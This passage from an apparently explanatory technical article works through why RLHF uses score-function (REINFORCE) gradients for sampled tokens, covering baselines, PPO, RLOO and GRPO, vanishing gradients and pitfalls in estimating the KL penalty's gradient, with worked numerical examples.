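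In the counterexample, the observed value is 0, and the model predicts a value near 5 if a hidden number z is positive and near −2 otherwise. The observation therefore makes a negative z more likely. A Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 1 approximates the distribution of z. The reparameterised part of the gradient is −θ, so training with that part alone would settle at θ = 0, as if the observation were uninformative. The full gradient is −θ − 10.5φ(θ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and −10.5 is the jump at z = 0. At θ = 0 the full gradient is about −4.2, and the true optimum is near θ = −1.45.

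Lee and colleagues tested their estimator on three small models, each with between 24 and 80 "if" statements. The models described a room's temperature control, a person's text messages and influenza deaths. With one sample per update and the smaller of two step sizes, their estimator's average variance was about 1/36 of the score-function estimator's for the text messages, 1/200 for influenza and 1/540,000 for the temperature model. For the text messages and influenza, it was also close to the variance of reparameterisation alone.

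Updates with the boundary term took up to 1.72 times as long as updates with reparameterisation alone. But reparameterisation alone reached worse solutions on the temperature model, and Lee and colleagues tentatively attribute this to that method's bias.

They point out that Gumbel-max would put discrete variables in the same form, since a program can write the argmax as a series of "if" statements, but they left this to future work. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the noise space has 50,000 regions, one for each winning token, and about 1.25 billion pairs of regions share a boundary. An estimator could pick boundaries at random, but for each one it would need the reward on both sides, which requires two complete responses. Their implementation also accepts only programs without loops, and a language model generates text in a loop.

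### Stochastic derivatives

Arya and colleagues compute the jump term for draws that are discrete from the start. Alongside each sampled value X, their method keeps an ordinary derivative δ, an alternative value Y to which the draw could jump, and a weight w, the rate at which the probability of that jump grows with the parameter. For a reward f that depends on the parameter only through a discrete X, δ is zero and the gradient estimate is

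w (f(Y) − f(X))

In the two-token example at θ = 0, raising θ can only turn B into A, so the estimate is zero when the program samples A. When it samples B, the alternative is A. Flips occur at a rate of 0.25 per unit of θ across all draws, and half of all draws are B, so the weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The two estimates are equally likely, so they average to the correct 0.25.

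With more than two tokens, the alternatives depend on how the program uses the noise. Take the logits 2, 1 and 0, call the three rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, and raise the first logit. With a single uniform number, the cut-off points move, and draws flip only between neighbouring tokens. The gradient is

0.223(R₁ − R₂) + 0.060(R₂ − R₃)

With Gumbel-max, a higher first logit can only make the first token win, so the gradient is

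0.163(R₁ − R₂) + 0.060(R₁ − R₃)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same total in both cases, but single estimates can have different variances.

A longer program needs a rule for combining jumps. If an early token changes, the model must regenerate the rest of the response from the new context. Two jumps in the same infinitesimal step are too improbable to matter, so each alternative needs only one initial change. Arya and colleagues also keep only one alternative at a time, which they choose at random in proportion to the weights. This limits the extra computation to a constant factor and leaves the estimate unbiased, though it can add variance.

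They tested the method on small simulations. For a binomial count of successes in n trials, the variance of their estimator grows in proportion to n, while that of the score-function estimator grows in proportion to n³. They also differentiated a random version of the Game of Life, in which cells on a 25 × 25 board live or die according to their neighbours, and confirmed the result with finite differences. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) presents the approach as an alternative to replacing discrete operations in simulations with smooth ones.

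The main obstacle for a language model is that the unbiased method uses forward-mode differentiation, which carries the effect of one chosen parameter change through the program. Each run therefore gives one derivative, rather than all of them as in backpropagation. A full gradient for a model with 1.3 billion parameters would take 1.3 billion runs.

Arya and colleagues offer a smoothed version that works with backpropagation. It replaces the possible jump with its average size, so a jump of 1 at a rate of 2.5 becomes an ordinary derivative of 2.5. The result is again a weight multiplied by the slope of f, so by He and Wu's theorem the estimate is biased for some smooth functions. The bias disappears when f is linear between the sampled value and its alternatives, and it can be small in other cases. For the cube of a geometric random variable, a count of failures before the first success,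 it was below 0.5% when the probability of success was 0.01. Arya and colleagues wrote in 2022 that finding a better reverse-mode method was an important open problem for large-scale applications, ideally one that is unbiased and still compares nearby outcomes under shared noise.

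## The gradient that reinforcement learning uses instead

For a single token, a program can compute the true gradient without drawing any samples. If token i has probability pᵢ and reward Rᵢ, the average reward is Σ pᵢRᵢ. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token k is

∂E[R]/∂ℓₖ = pₖ(Rₖ − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.245 and the derivatives are −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022. A step along this gradient raises the logit of the second token, the only one with an above-average reward, and lowers the other two.

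The formula needs the reward of every token in the vocabulary. For one-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, this requires 50,000 runs of the reward model per prompt, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. Two-token responses require 2.5 billion runs, and T-token responses require the vocabulary size to the power T. Even with a vocabulary of two, the number quickly becomes too large. *Reparameterization and discrete coupling* counts 2ᵏ evaluations for k yes-or-no variables, which is about a million for k = 20 and 10³⁰ for k = 100.

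A compromise is to sample a response and then sum exactly over the alternatives at one position at a time. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla proposed a method of this kind, local expectation gradients, in 2015. In a language model, however, each alternative token needs its own continuation before the reward model can score it, so a 100-token response would require about 5 million further responses.

### The score-function identity

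Longer responses therefore require an estimate from samples. The quantity to estimate is the first sum from the product rule:

∇E[f(x)] = Σ f(x) ∇p(x)

The sum runs over all responses x. It is not an average that sampling can estimate directly, because ∇p(x) is not a probability. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) turns it into one:

Σ f(x) ∇p(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) ∇p(x)/p(x) = E[f(x) ∇log p(x)]

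The last step uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. To estimate the gradient, the program draws a response and multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability. The division by p(x) corrects for how often each response is drawn. A response with probability 1/1,000 appears once in a thousand draws on average, so its contribution is multiplied by 1,000.

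This is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call ∇log p(x) the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions. Here the language model is the policy and its response is the action, so the same estimate is also called a policy gradient.

The derivation differentiates only the probabilities, which are smooth in θ. The sampled response stays fixed and only the value of f is used, so f can jump, be flat almost everywhere or have no known formula. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions*, an introduction to the method for text generation, gives human ratings as an example of an unknown function. Its example of a function without a useful derivative is BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a reference translation. It also describes systems that translate a question into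 a formal query, run the query and compare the result with the known answer. In RLHF, the estimator does not use the reward model's derivatives with respect to its input embeddings.

The program multiplies log p(x) by the reward, treats both the response and the reward as constants, and runs backpropagation. Suppose the model samples the second of the three tokens. The derivatives of its log-probability with respect to the three logits are −0.67, 0.76 and −0.09. These are the pretraining derivatives from the earlier example with their signs reversed, because pretraining lowers a loss and reinforcement learning raises a reward. With a reward of 1, the update is the same as a pretraining update on text the model wrote. A larger reward makes the update larger, and a negative reward reverses it.

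The identity holds only if the probabilities are differentiable and the set of possible outcomes does not change with θ. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a uniform draw between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function estimate averages −1/2 because it leaves out the new outcomes that become possible as θ grows. A softmax gives every token a positive probability at any finite logits, so this problem does not arise when a model samples from its full vocabulary.

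### Williams and REINFORCE

Several groups derived the estimator independently in the 1960s. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 1967 paper by Miller on the design of stable nuclear reactors and a 1969 work by Rubinstein on Monte Carlo optimisation. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for neural networks and named the resulting algorithms REINFORCE. The name abbreviates a formula for the change in each weight:

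change in weight = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × derivative of log-probability

Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average of these changes is the learning rate times the gradient of the average reward. He also proved this for episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a reward model scores only a language model's complete responses. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the program adds up their gradients and multiplies the total by the reward.

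In the same article, published 21 years before the variational autoencoder, Williams reparameterised a Gaussian draw and noted that backpropagation could then pass through the random number generator. He observed that if a unit outputs 0 or 1 and the function after it is nonlinear, the derivative of the average may have no particular relation to the average derivative. He suggested using backpropagation through Gaussian units inside a network and REINFORCE at its output.

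### Two tokens again

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the logit of A is θ and the logit of B is 0. The derivative of log p(A) with respect to θ is 1 − p(A), and the derivative of log p(B) is −p(A). At θ = 0 these are 0.5 and −0.5.

With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 when A is sampled and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 when B is. A and B are equally likely, so the average is 0.25, the true gradient that the pathwise calculation missed. The variance of the estimate is 0.0625.

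Suppose the reward model adds 10 to every score, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. A is still better by 1, so the true gradient is still 0.25. The estimates become 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 10 × (−0.5) = −5, which still average 0.25, but their variance rises to about 27.6. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient would take 100 samples with the original rewards and 44,100 with the new ones.

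The update also has the wrong sign half the time. When the model samples B, the worse token, the reward of 10 makes B more probable. Training works on average only because A's updates are slightly larger. Williams described the same behaviour in a single two-valued unit whose rewards are always positive. The unit's weight follows a random walk that drifts towards the better output but can settle on the worse one.

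### Baselines

Subtracting the average reward, 10.5, from each reward solves the problem. A's adjusted reward is 0.5 and its estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B's adjusted reward is −0.5 and its estimate is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both samples now give the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

The number 10.5 is a baseline, and subtracting any baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged. The subtraction changes the average estimate by −E[b ∇log p(x)], and

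E[b ∇log p(x)] = b Σ p(x) ∇p(x)/p(x) = b ∇Σ p(x) = b ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the gradient, but it can greatly change the variance of estimates of it from samples.

The proof takes b out of the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that a language model's baseline may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the response given the prompt. If b were the response's own reward, every estimate would be zero. Sampling four responses to a prompt and subtracting their average reward from each reward is a milder violation, because each response contributes a quarter of its own baseline. The average gradient then keeps its direction but shrinks to three quarters of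 its true size. To avoid such a bias, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* computes each response's baseline from another, independent response. Among common algorithms, PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline, while RLOO and GRPO compute it from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

The average reward is the usual choice, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it the baseline that minimises variance. This is true in the example with equal probabilities but not in general. Williams had already pointed out that minimising the variance leads to a different quantity, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives it for language models. If s is the gradient of the response's log-probability, the best baseline is

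b* = E[f(x) ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

It is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with a larger s. For example, if A has probability 0.9, the derivatives of the log-probabilities are 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so B, the rarer token, affects the variance far more. The table gives the variance of a one-sample estimate. The true gradient is 0.09 in both columns.

| Baseline | Rewards 11 and 10 | Rewards 1 and 0 |
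|---|---|---|
| None | 9.18 | 0.0009 |
| Average reward (10.9 or 0.9) | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Best baseline (10.1 or 0.1) | 0 | 0 |

Using the average reward as the baseline removes more than 99% of the variance when the rewards are 11 and 10. But when the rewards are 1 and 0, it makes the variance 64 times larger than with no baseline. Having no baseline is the same as using a baseline of 0, which is closer to the best value of 0.1 than the average of 0.9 is. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that a running average of past rewards does not guarantee a lower variance.

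In practice the average reward is often good enough as a baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that it is close to the best baseline when the reward and the size of s are only loosely correlated. The average reward is also easier to estimate. Williams reports that in Dayan's 1990 simulations, the variance-minimising baseline seemed to speed up convergence only slightly compared with the average reward.

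### The same problem with both estimators

The score-function estimator also works for continuous draws, which allows a direct comparison with the pathwise gradient. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of log p(z) with respect to μ is (z − μ)/σ², which equals ε when σ = 1. In the earlier example with f(z) = z² and μ = σ = 1, the score-function estimate is therefore z²ε, while the pathwise estimate is 2z. The same five values of ε give these results:

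| ε | z | Pathwise estimate for μ | Score-function estimate for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.375 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.375 |

Both columns average 2, the true gradient, but almost all of the score-function average comes from the last row. Over all Gaussian draws, the score-function estimate has a variance of 30, compared with 4 for the pathwise estimate, so it needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same accuracy. For the derivative with respect to σ, the variances are 136 and 12.

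A baseline helps but does not close the gap. Subtracting the average of f, which is 2, lowers the score-function variance for μ from 30 to 18. The best baseline, 4, lowers it to 14.

The pathwise estimate has an advantage here because it uses the slope of f, which shows from a single draw which way to move z. The score-function estimate uses only the value of f at z. One value cannot show whether a larger z would be better, so finding the direction requires comparing many draws.

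### More dimensions and longer responses

The difference grows with the number of random quantities. Suppose z has D coordinates, each an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f(z) is their sum. The derivative of the expected sum with respect to each mean is 1. Backpropagation returns exactly 1 for every coordinate from a single draw, so the pathwise estimate has zero variance. The score-function estimate for one coordinate is the sum multiplied by that coordinate's noise, and its variance is D + 1. With 100 coordinates, its standard deviation is about ten times the gradient. Most of this noise comes from the other 99 coordinates, which change the sum but do not depend on that coordinate's mean.

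If each coordinate has mean 0.5 instead, the sum averages D/2 and the variance rises to D²/4 + D + 1, or 2,601 for D = 100. Subtracting a baseline of D/2 brings the variance back to 101. Mohamed and colleagues also find that the variance grows with the square of the number of terms when they plot a similar sum, without a baseline, for the derivative with respect to σ.

Tokens behave in the same way. Suppose a response has T tokens, each A or B with probability 0.5 and each with its own logit, and the reward is the number of As. Raising one logit increases the average reward at a rate of 0.25, as before. With the average reward T/2 as the baseline, the variance of the estimate for one logit is (T − 1)/16. This is zero for a single token, as in the earlier example, but 6.2 for 100 tokens. With 100 tokens, a program would need 9,900 responses to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

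The estimator multiplies the log-probability gradients of all the tokens by the same reward, so if a response earns a high reward because of one good sentence, the update also makes its weak sentences more probable. Only averaging over many responses separates the good sentences from the weak ones. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow and that its episodic version was especially slow, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

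In a real language model, the same weights affect every position, so how much a longer response degrades the gradient estimate depends on the reward. Suppose one parameter θ sets all T logits. If the reward counts the As, the gradient grows along with the noise, and the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.4 times the gradient. If the reward depends only on the first token, the gradient stays at 0.25 while the variance is again (T − 1)/16. Length therefore degrades the estimate most when a few tokens determine the reward and the rest only add noise.

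*From Outcomes to Actions* cites three earlier studies in which reinforcement learning for language agents (models that act over many steps) became less stable as interactions grew longer. It attributes the variance to two factors, the size of the log-probability gradient and the spread of the rewards after subtracting the baseline. The gradient is larger for rare actions. In the two-token case, the derivative has size 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and size 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. The paper adds that these gradients can be unbounded, but the derivative of a log-probability with respect to any logit of a single softmax is at most 1 in size. The contributions of many tokens can still add up.

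### When the pathwise gradient is the noisier one

Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators on a problem with continuous variables, fitting a model that classifies breast tumours from 31 features. They used 569 cases and a Gaussian distribution over the model's weights. The pathwise gradient had lower variance, and training with it converged faster. With five samples per update, the score-function estimator needed a learning rate ten times smaller to avoid diverging. More samples or a baseline narrowed the gap.

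Pathwise gradients do not always have lower variance, although such results have led to the common claim that they do. Mohamed and colleagues disprove this claim using two families of functions, cos(kz) and exp(−kz²), in which k controls how rapidly the function varies. With μ = σ = 1, the variances of one-draw gradient estimates for μ are as follows.

| f(z) | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance |
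|---|---|---|
| cos(0.5z) | 0.039 | 0.46 |
| cos(5z) | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| exp(−0.1z²) | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| exp(−10z²) | 0.94 | 0.077 |

The pathwise gradient is far more accurate for the slowly varying functions, but the score-function gradient is more accurate for the rapidly varying ones. With cos(5z), the pathwise variance is 25 times as large as the score-function variance. The value of cos(kz) always lies between −1 and 1, so a larger k does not make the score-function estimate much noisier. But the pathwise estimate is the function's slope, which can be as large as k. The function exp(−10z²) is a narrow spike around zero with steep sides. Most draws miss the spike and give a value close to zero, which keeps the score-function variance low, but draws that land on its sides give large slopes in opposite directions, which increases the pathwise variance.

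Mohamed and colleagues add that machine-learning systems often learn f during training, so the estimator that is better at the start may be worse later. In a variational autoencoder, for example, f depends on the decoder, which changes with every update. A long chain of differentiable steps can also make f very steep.

A jump is the extreme case of steepness. The earlier function jumps from 0 to 1 as z becomes positive, and the pathwise gradient misses this jump. The score-function estimate of the gradient with respect to μ is ε when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the correct value, 0.24, and its variance is 0.54.

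## One RLHF training step, followed backwards

The score-function estimator turns rewards and log-probabilities into a gradient. To show where a training program uses it, this section follows a single update from the prompt to the reward and back. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the example, an early OpenAI system, in detail. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style.

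### From the prompt to the reward

The program starts with a batch of 1,024 prompts, each an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens. For each prompt, GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token and records its index in the vocabulary, an integer. It then looks up the token's row in the embedding table and feeds those 1,280 numbers back into GPT-2. After 24 rounds, the response is a list of 24 integers.

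The reward model takes the prompt and these integers as input. It started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and was then trained on human comparisons. Its first operation is another table lookup, which turns the integers into embedding vectors. The remaining layers turn the vectors into a score, r(x).

The program then subtracts the KL penalty:

R(x) = r(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x))

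Here π(x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π_ref(x) is its probability under the frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score is 1.3, β is 0.1, and the response is 7.4 times as probable under the model in training as under the reference. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the penalty is 0.2 and the full reward is 1.1. The update should now change GPT-2's weights to raise the average of R.

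### The backward pass

Suppose a programmer asks for the derivative of the score with respect to GPT-2's weights. Backpropagation starts at the score and works back through the reward model, whose layers are as smooth as those of a variational autoencoder's decoder. This gives a correct derivative for each of the 30,720 coordinates in the embedding vectors of the 24 sampled tokens.

The next operation on the way back is the table lookup. If the sampled index is 318, the lookup returns row 318, which depends on the table's contents and on the integer 318. The table belongs to the frozen reward model, and the row has no derivative with respect to the integer.

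Backpropagation can go one operation further if the lookup is written as a multiplication. Multiplying a one-hot vector, with a 1 at entry 318 and zeros elsewhere, by the table gives the same row. This multiplication is differentiable, so backpropagation returns 50,257 derivatives for each position in the response, one per vocabulary item. But the one-hot vector comes from the random draw, so its derivative with respect to every logit is zero, as with the argmax in Gumbel-max. At this point, a variational autoencoder has the formula μ + σε, whose derivative is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ.

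Lookups inside the language model break the path in the same way. The third token influences the fourth because its embedding is used to compute the fourth token's logits. Backpropagation from those logits passes through GPT-2's layers to the third token's embedding and stops at the lookup that supplied it. The resulting gradient therefore omits how a weight affects which token is drawn at each position, and how a different token would have affected every later draw.

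Backpropagation still captures some influence between positions. GPT-2 computes internal vectors at every position, and later positions use the vectors from earlier ones. For a fixed text, these vectors are smooth functions of the weights, so backpropagation can calculate how a weight changes the probability of the 24th token through the vectors at the first. It misses only the weight's influence on which text the program samples.

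### The surrogate loss

To get the policy gradient from ordinary software, the programmer writes a loss that the software can handle:

loss = −A · Σₜ log π(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A, usually called the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline. The program treats the tokens as given and marks A as a constant with an instruction called stop-gradient or detach. The derivative of the loss is then −A ∇log π(x), so a descent step on the loss is a step along the policy gradient. Since the text already exists, the program can compute all 24 log-probabilities in one parallel pass, as in pretraining.

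With logits of 2, 1 and 0 again, and a reward of 1 for the second token and 0 for the others, the average reward is 0.245, which serves as the baseline. If the program samples the second token, the advantage is 0.755 and the loss is 0.755 × 1.41 = 1.06. Its derivatives with respect to the three logits are 0.50, −0.57 and 0.07. Averaged over the three possible draws, weighted by their probabilities, the derivatives are 0.163, −0.185 and 0.022. These are the exact derivatives of the average reward with their signs reversed.

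This is a surrogate loss, because its gradient is useful but its value does not measure progress. Suppose token A earns 1, token B earns 0, and there is no baseline. The average loss is −p(A) log p(A), which approaches zero both when the model almost always picks A and when it almost never does.

The surrogate loss also accounts for the effect of early tokens on later ones. Suppose the first token of a response is A or B with equal probability, and the reward depends only on the second token. The second token earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B. Raising the logit of A increases the average reward at a rate of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175. No derivative passes from the second token to the first, but multiplying each reward by the gradient of the first token's log-probability still gives 0.175 on average, because responses that start with A earn the reward more often.

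One update can use both kinds of gradient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a variant, PPO-ptx, that adds the log-probability of pretraining text to the RLHF objective. Plain backpropagation gives the right gradient for the added term, but the reward term needs the surrogate loss.

Because the reward enters the loss only as a number, the software cannot detect a mistake in it. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also changed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Their instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that. They noticed only after training had finished.

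### The reasons that the early papers give

Three of the best-known early RLHF papers give reasons other than the missing derivative for choosing reinforcement learning.

Ziegler and colleagues want to apply reinforcement learning to tasks that only human judgment can define. They focus on language tasks that have too little supervised data and for which a formula such as BLEU is a poor substitute for the real goal. They also argue that supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own samples. They mention an alternative to reinforcement learning, a dialogue system that asks people what it should have said and then continues supervised training on their answers.

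*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticises the supervised loss. This loss penalises an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym, and it trains the model to imitate every human summary, including the bad ones. The results support this criticism. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. The InstructGPT paper similarly argues that predicting the next token of a web page differs from following instructions, and takes its reinforcement learning step from Stiennon and colleagues.

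These are reasons to score the model's own samples, but they do not explain why RLHF should use a policy gradient. That choice is partly historical. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), RLHF took its optimisation methods from control problems and kept them largely unchanged when it moved to language.

The explanation from discreteness appears in a later paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling during training. They describe the standard RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and write that "[d]ue to the discrete nature of language generation, this objective is not differentiable". They add that it is typically optimised with reinforcement learning.

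Taken literally, the sentence is wrong, because the average reward and the KL term both vary smoothly with the weights. The reward of a sampled response, however, has no useful derivative. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states more accurately that the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens, and then gives the score-function identity. The paper's own rewards, for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests, would have no useful derivative even without the sampling step.

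### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO reduce the noise

The plain surrogate loss gives an unbiased but noisy gradient estimate and uses each response once. Common RLHF algorithms differ mainly in their baselines and in how often they reuse each response.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which all three early papers used, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far. This value network supplies a separate baseline for each position. In the two-token example, an accurate network would predict 0.55 before the first token, 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B. PPO can use the change in the prediction as the first token's advantage, which is 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B. Multiplying by the log-probability gradients, 0.5 and −0.5, gives 0.175 in both cases, so the estimate has zero variance. If the program instead used the final reward minus 0.55, the randomness of the second draw would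 raise the variance to 0.031, a standard deviation about as large as the gradient.

The value network has to learn these predictions, and its errors can bias the gradient. The network also takes memory and compute. Stiennon and colleagues used a value network as large as the language model and gave it entirely separate parameters, so that training it would not damage the language model early on.

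PPO also takes several steps on the same batch. After one step the model's probabilities have changed, so the old responses no longer come from the current distribution. PPO corrects for this by replacing the log-probability in the loss with a ratio,

ρₜ = π_new(xₜ | earlier text) / π_old(xₜ | earlier text)

and multiplying it by the advantage. On the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient equals the policy gradient. Later the ratios drift, and PPO stops rewarding further drift beyond a limit. If the limit is 20%, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.20 contributes no further gradient once its probability passes 0.24.

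The ratio for each token leaves out the changed probabilities of the tokens before it. Including them would remove a bias but add a lot of variance, because small changes multiply. If each of 24 tokens became 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole response would be 3.2.

Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in total and took four steps per batch, which makes about 7,800 updates. People labelled at most about 60,000 comparisons for the reward model, so reinforcement learning used far more samples. In a test with a smaller model and a known reward, the model was still well short of their estimate of the best achievable reward after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

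REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use a value network. For each prompt, it samples several responses and gives each one a baseline equal to the average reward of the others, which keeps the gradient unbiased.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, but subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. In its usual form it keeps PPO's ratios and limit, so it can reuse samples. The division has a large effect when rewards differ little, as these advantages for two groups of four responses show:

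| Rewards in the group | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

GRPO makes the same update for both groups. This helps if the difference of 0.01 reflects real quality, and does harm if it is a reward model error. RLOO and GRPO usually give every token in a response the same advantage, so they keep the noise that an accurate value network would remove.

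Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF does not need most of PPO's components, because it starts from a good pretrained language model. In their comparison, REINFORCE-style methods, including RLOO, did better than PPO.

Starting from a pretrained model reduces the gradient noise that comes from sampling tokens. For one token, the average squared size of the log-probability gradient with respect to the logits is 1 − Σpᵢ². This is almost exactly 1 for an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens, and at most 0.19 for a pretrained model that gives one token a probability of 0.9. Many positions in fluent text have an obvious next token, so they add little noise. The calculation does not cover noise from the rewards, which depends on the task.

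More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues used REINFORCE with a simple baseline to train networks of language-model agents that pass text to one another. They froze the underlying model, trained only small added modules, and gave every agent the same final reward. The trained networks beat both untrained collaboration methods and trained comparison systems on reasoning and coding tasks. However, large networks could fail when trained from scratch, and did better when grown from smaller trained ones. One possible cause is noise in the gradient estimate, since each extra agent adds more sampled text but there is still only one reward.

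### When the true gradient is small

More samples and better baselines reduce variance, but they do not help when the expected gradient is close to zero. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of the reward under the model is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible.

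The score-function identity gives a simple version of the argument. With the average reward as the baseline, the gradient is the average of (R − R̄) times s, where s is the gradient of the log-probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖∇E[R]‖ ≤ √E[(R − R̄)²] · √E[‖s‖²]

The first factor on the right is the standard deviation of the reward. If it is tiny and s is moderate, the gradient must be tiny too.

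Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a wrong one otherwise, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.001, and its standard deviation per sample is only 0.032. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the correct answer's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, so the gradient is very small even though the average reward could rise to 1.

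This near-zero value has a different cause from the zero in the backward pass, which arises because the pathwise calculation omits the effect of the sampling. Here the average reward is almost flat, so any unbiased estimator, including a reparameterisation trick that worked for tokens, would also average about 0.001.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not solve the problem either. With groups of four, all four responses fail 99.6% of the time, and the update is then zero. Averaged over all groups, including the rare ones with a success, the update is about 1.7 times the true gradient, which is still very small.

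Razin and colleagues found that such vanishing gradients were common on a benchmark for reinforcement fine-tuning and made reward maximisation extremely slow. The most promising remedy they examined was supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which was already standard practice. In the example, if supervised training first raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.2, the derivative would rise to 0.16. This is another reason to put supervised fine-tuning first, as InstructGPT did. It also adds relatively little compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took about a twelfth of the compute of the reinforcement learning that followed.

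### A KL penalty with no effect

The KL penalty invites the same mistake as the reward, but in a form that software doesn't flag. The penalty is an average over sampled responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[L(x)], where L(x) = log π(x) − log π_ref(x)

For a sampled response, L(x) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Unlike the reward model's score, it also depends directly on the model's weights, so backpropagation returns a nonzero gradient. However, Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that adding L(x) to the loss as a penalty and differentiating it has no effect on average.

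The reference model is fixed, so the derivative of L(x) is just ∇log π(x). The proof for baselines showed that this averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to 1. The reference has dropped out entirely, and the update would be the same for any reference model. The missing part comes from the product rule, which gives

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[L(x) ∇log π(x)] + E[∇L(x)]

The second average is zero, so the whole gradient comes from the first, which the direct approach omits. A program with this mistake still reports a correct estimate of the divergence during training.

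Two other common estimates of the divergence come from a blog post by John Schulman. One is half the square of the log-ratio, ½L². The other, often called k3, is L + π_ref/π − 1. The ratio π_ref/π averages 1 over samples from π, so adding π_ref/π − 1 to L doesn't change the average, and it usually reduces the variance.

Differentiating ½L² gives L ∇log π, which is the missing term. This estimate therefore has the right gradient, although its value is biased.

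Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π. The part with 1 averages to zero. In the other part, averaging over samples from π cancels the division by π and leaves

−Σ π_ref(x) ∇log π(x) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of a different divergence, with the two distributions swapped. Most machine-learning papers call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse KL.

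For example, in the two-token model, suppose the current model has θ = 0, so A and B are equally likely, and the reference has θ = 1, so it gives A a probability of 0.731. The true divergence is 0.120. Its gradient is p(A)p(B) times the difference between the two log-ratios, or 0.25 × (−0.380 − 0.620) = −0.25. A descent step therefore raises θ towards the reference's value of 1.

| Estimate | Average value | Gradient if A | Gradient if B | Average gradient |
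|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.120 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ½L² | 0.132 | −0.190 | −0.310 | −0.25 |
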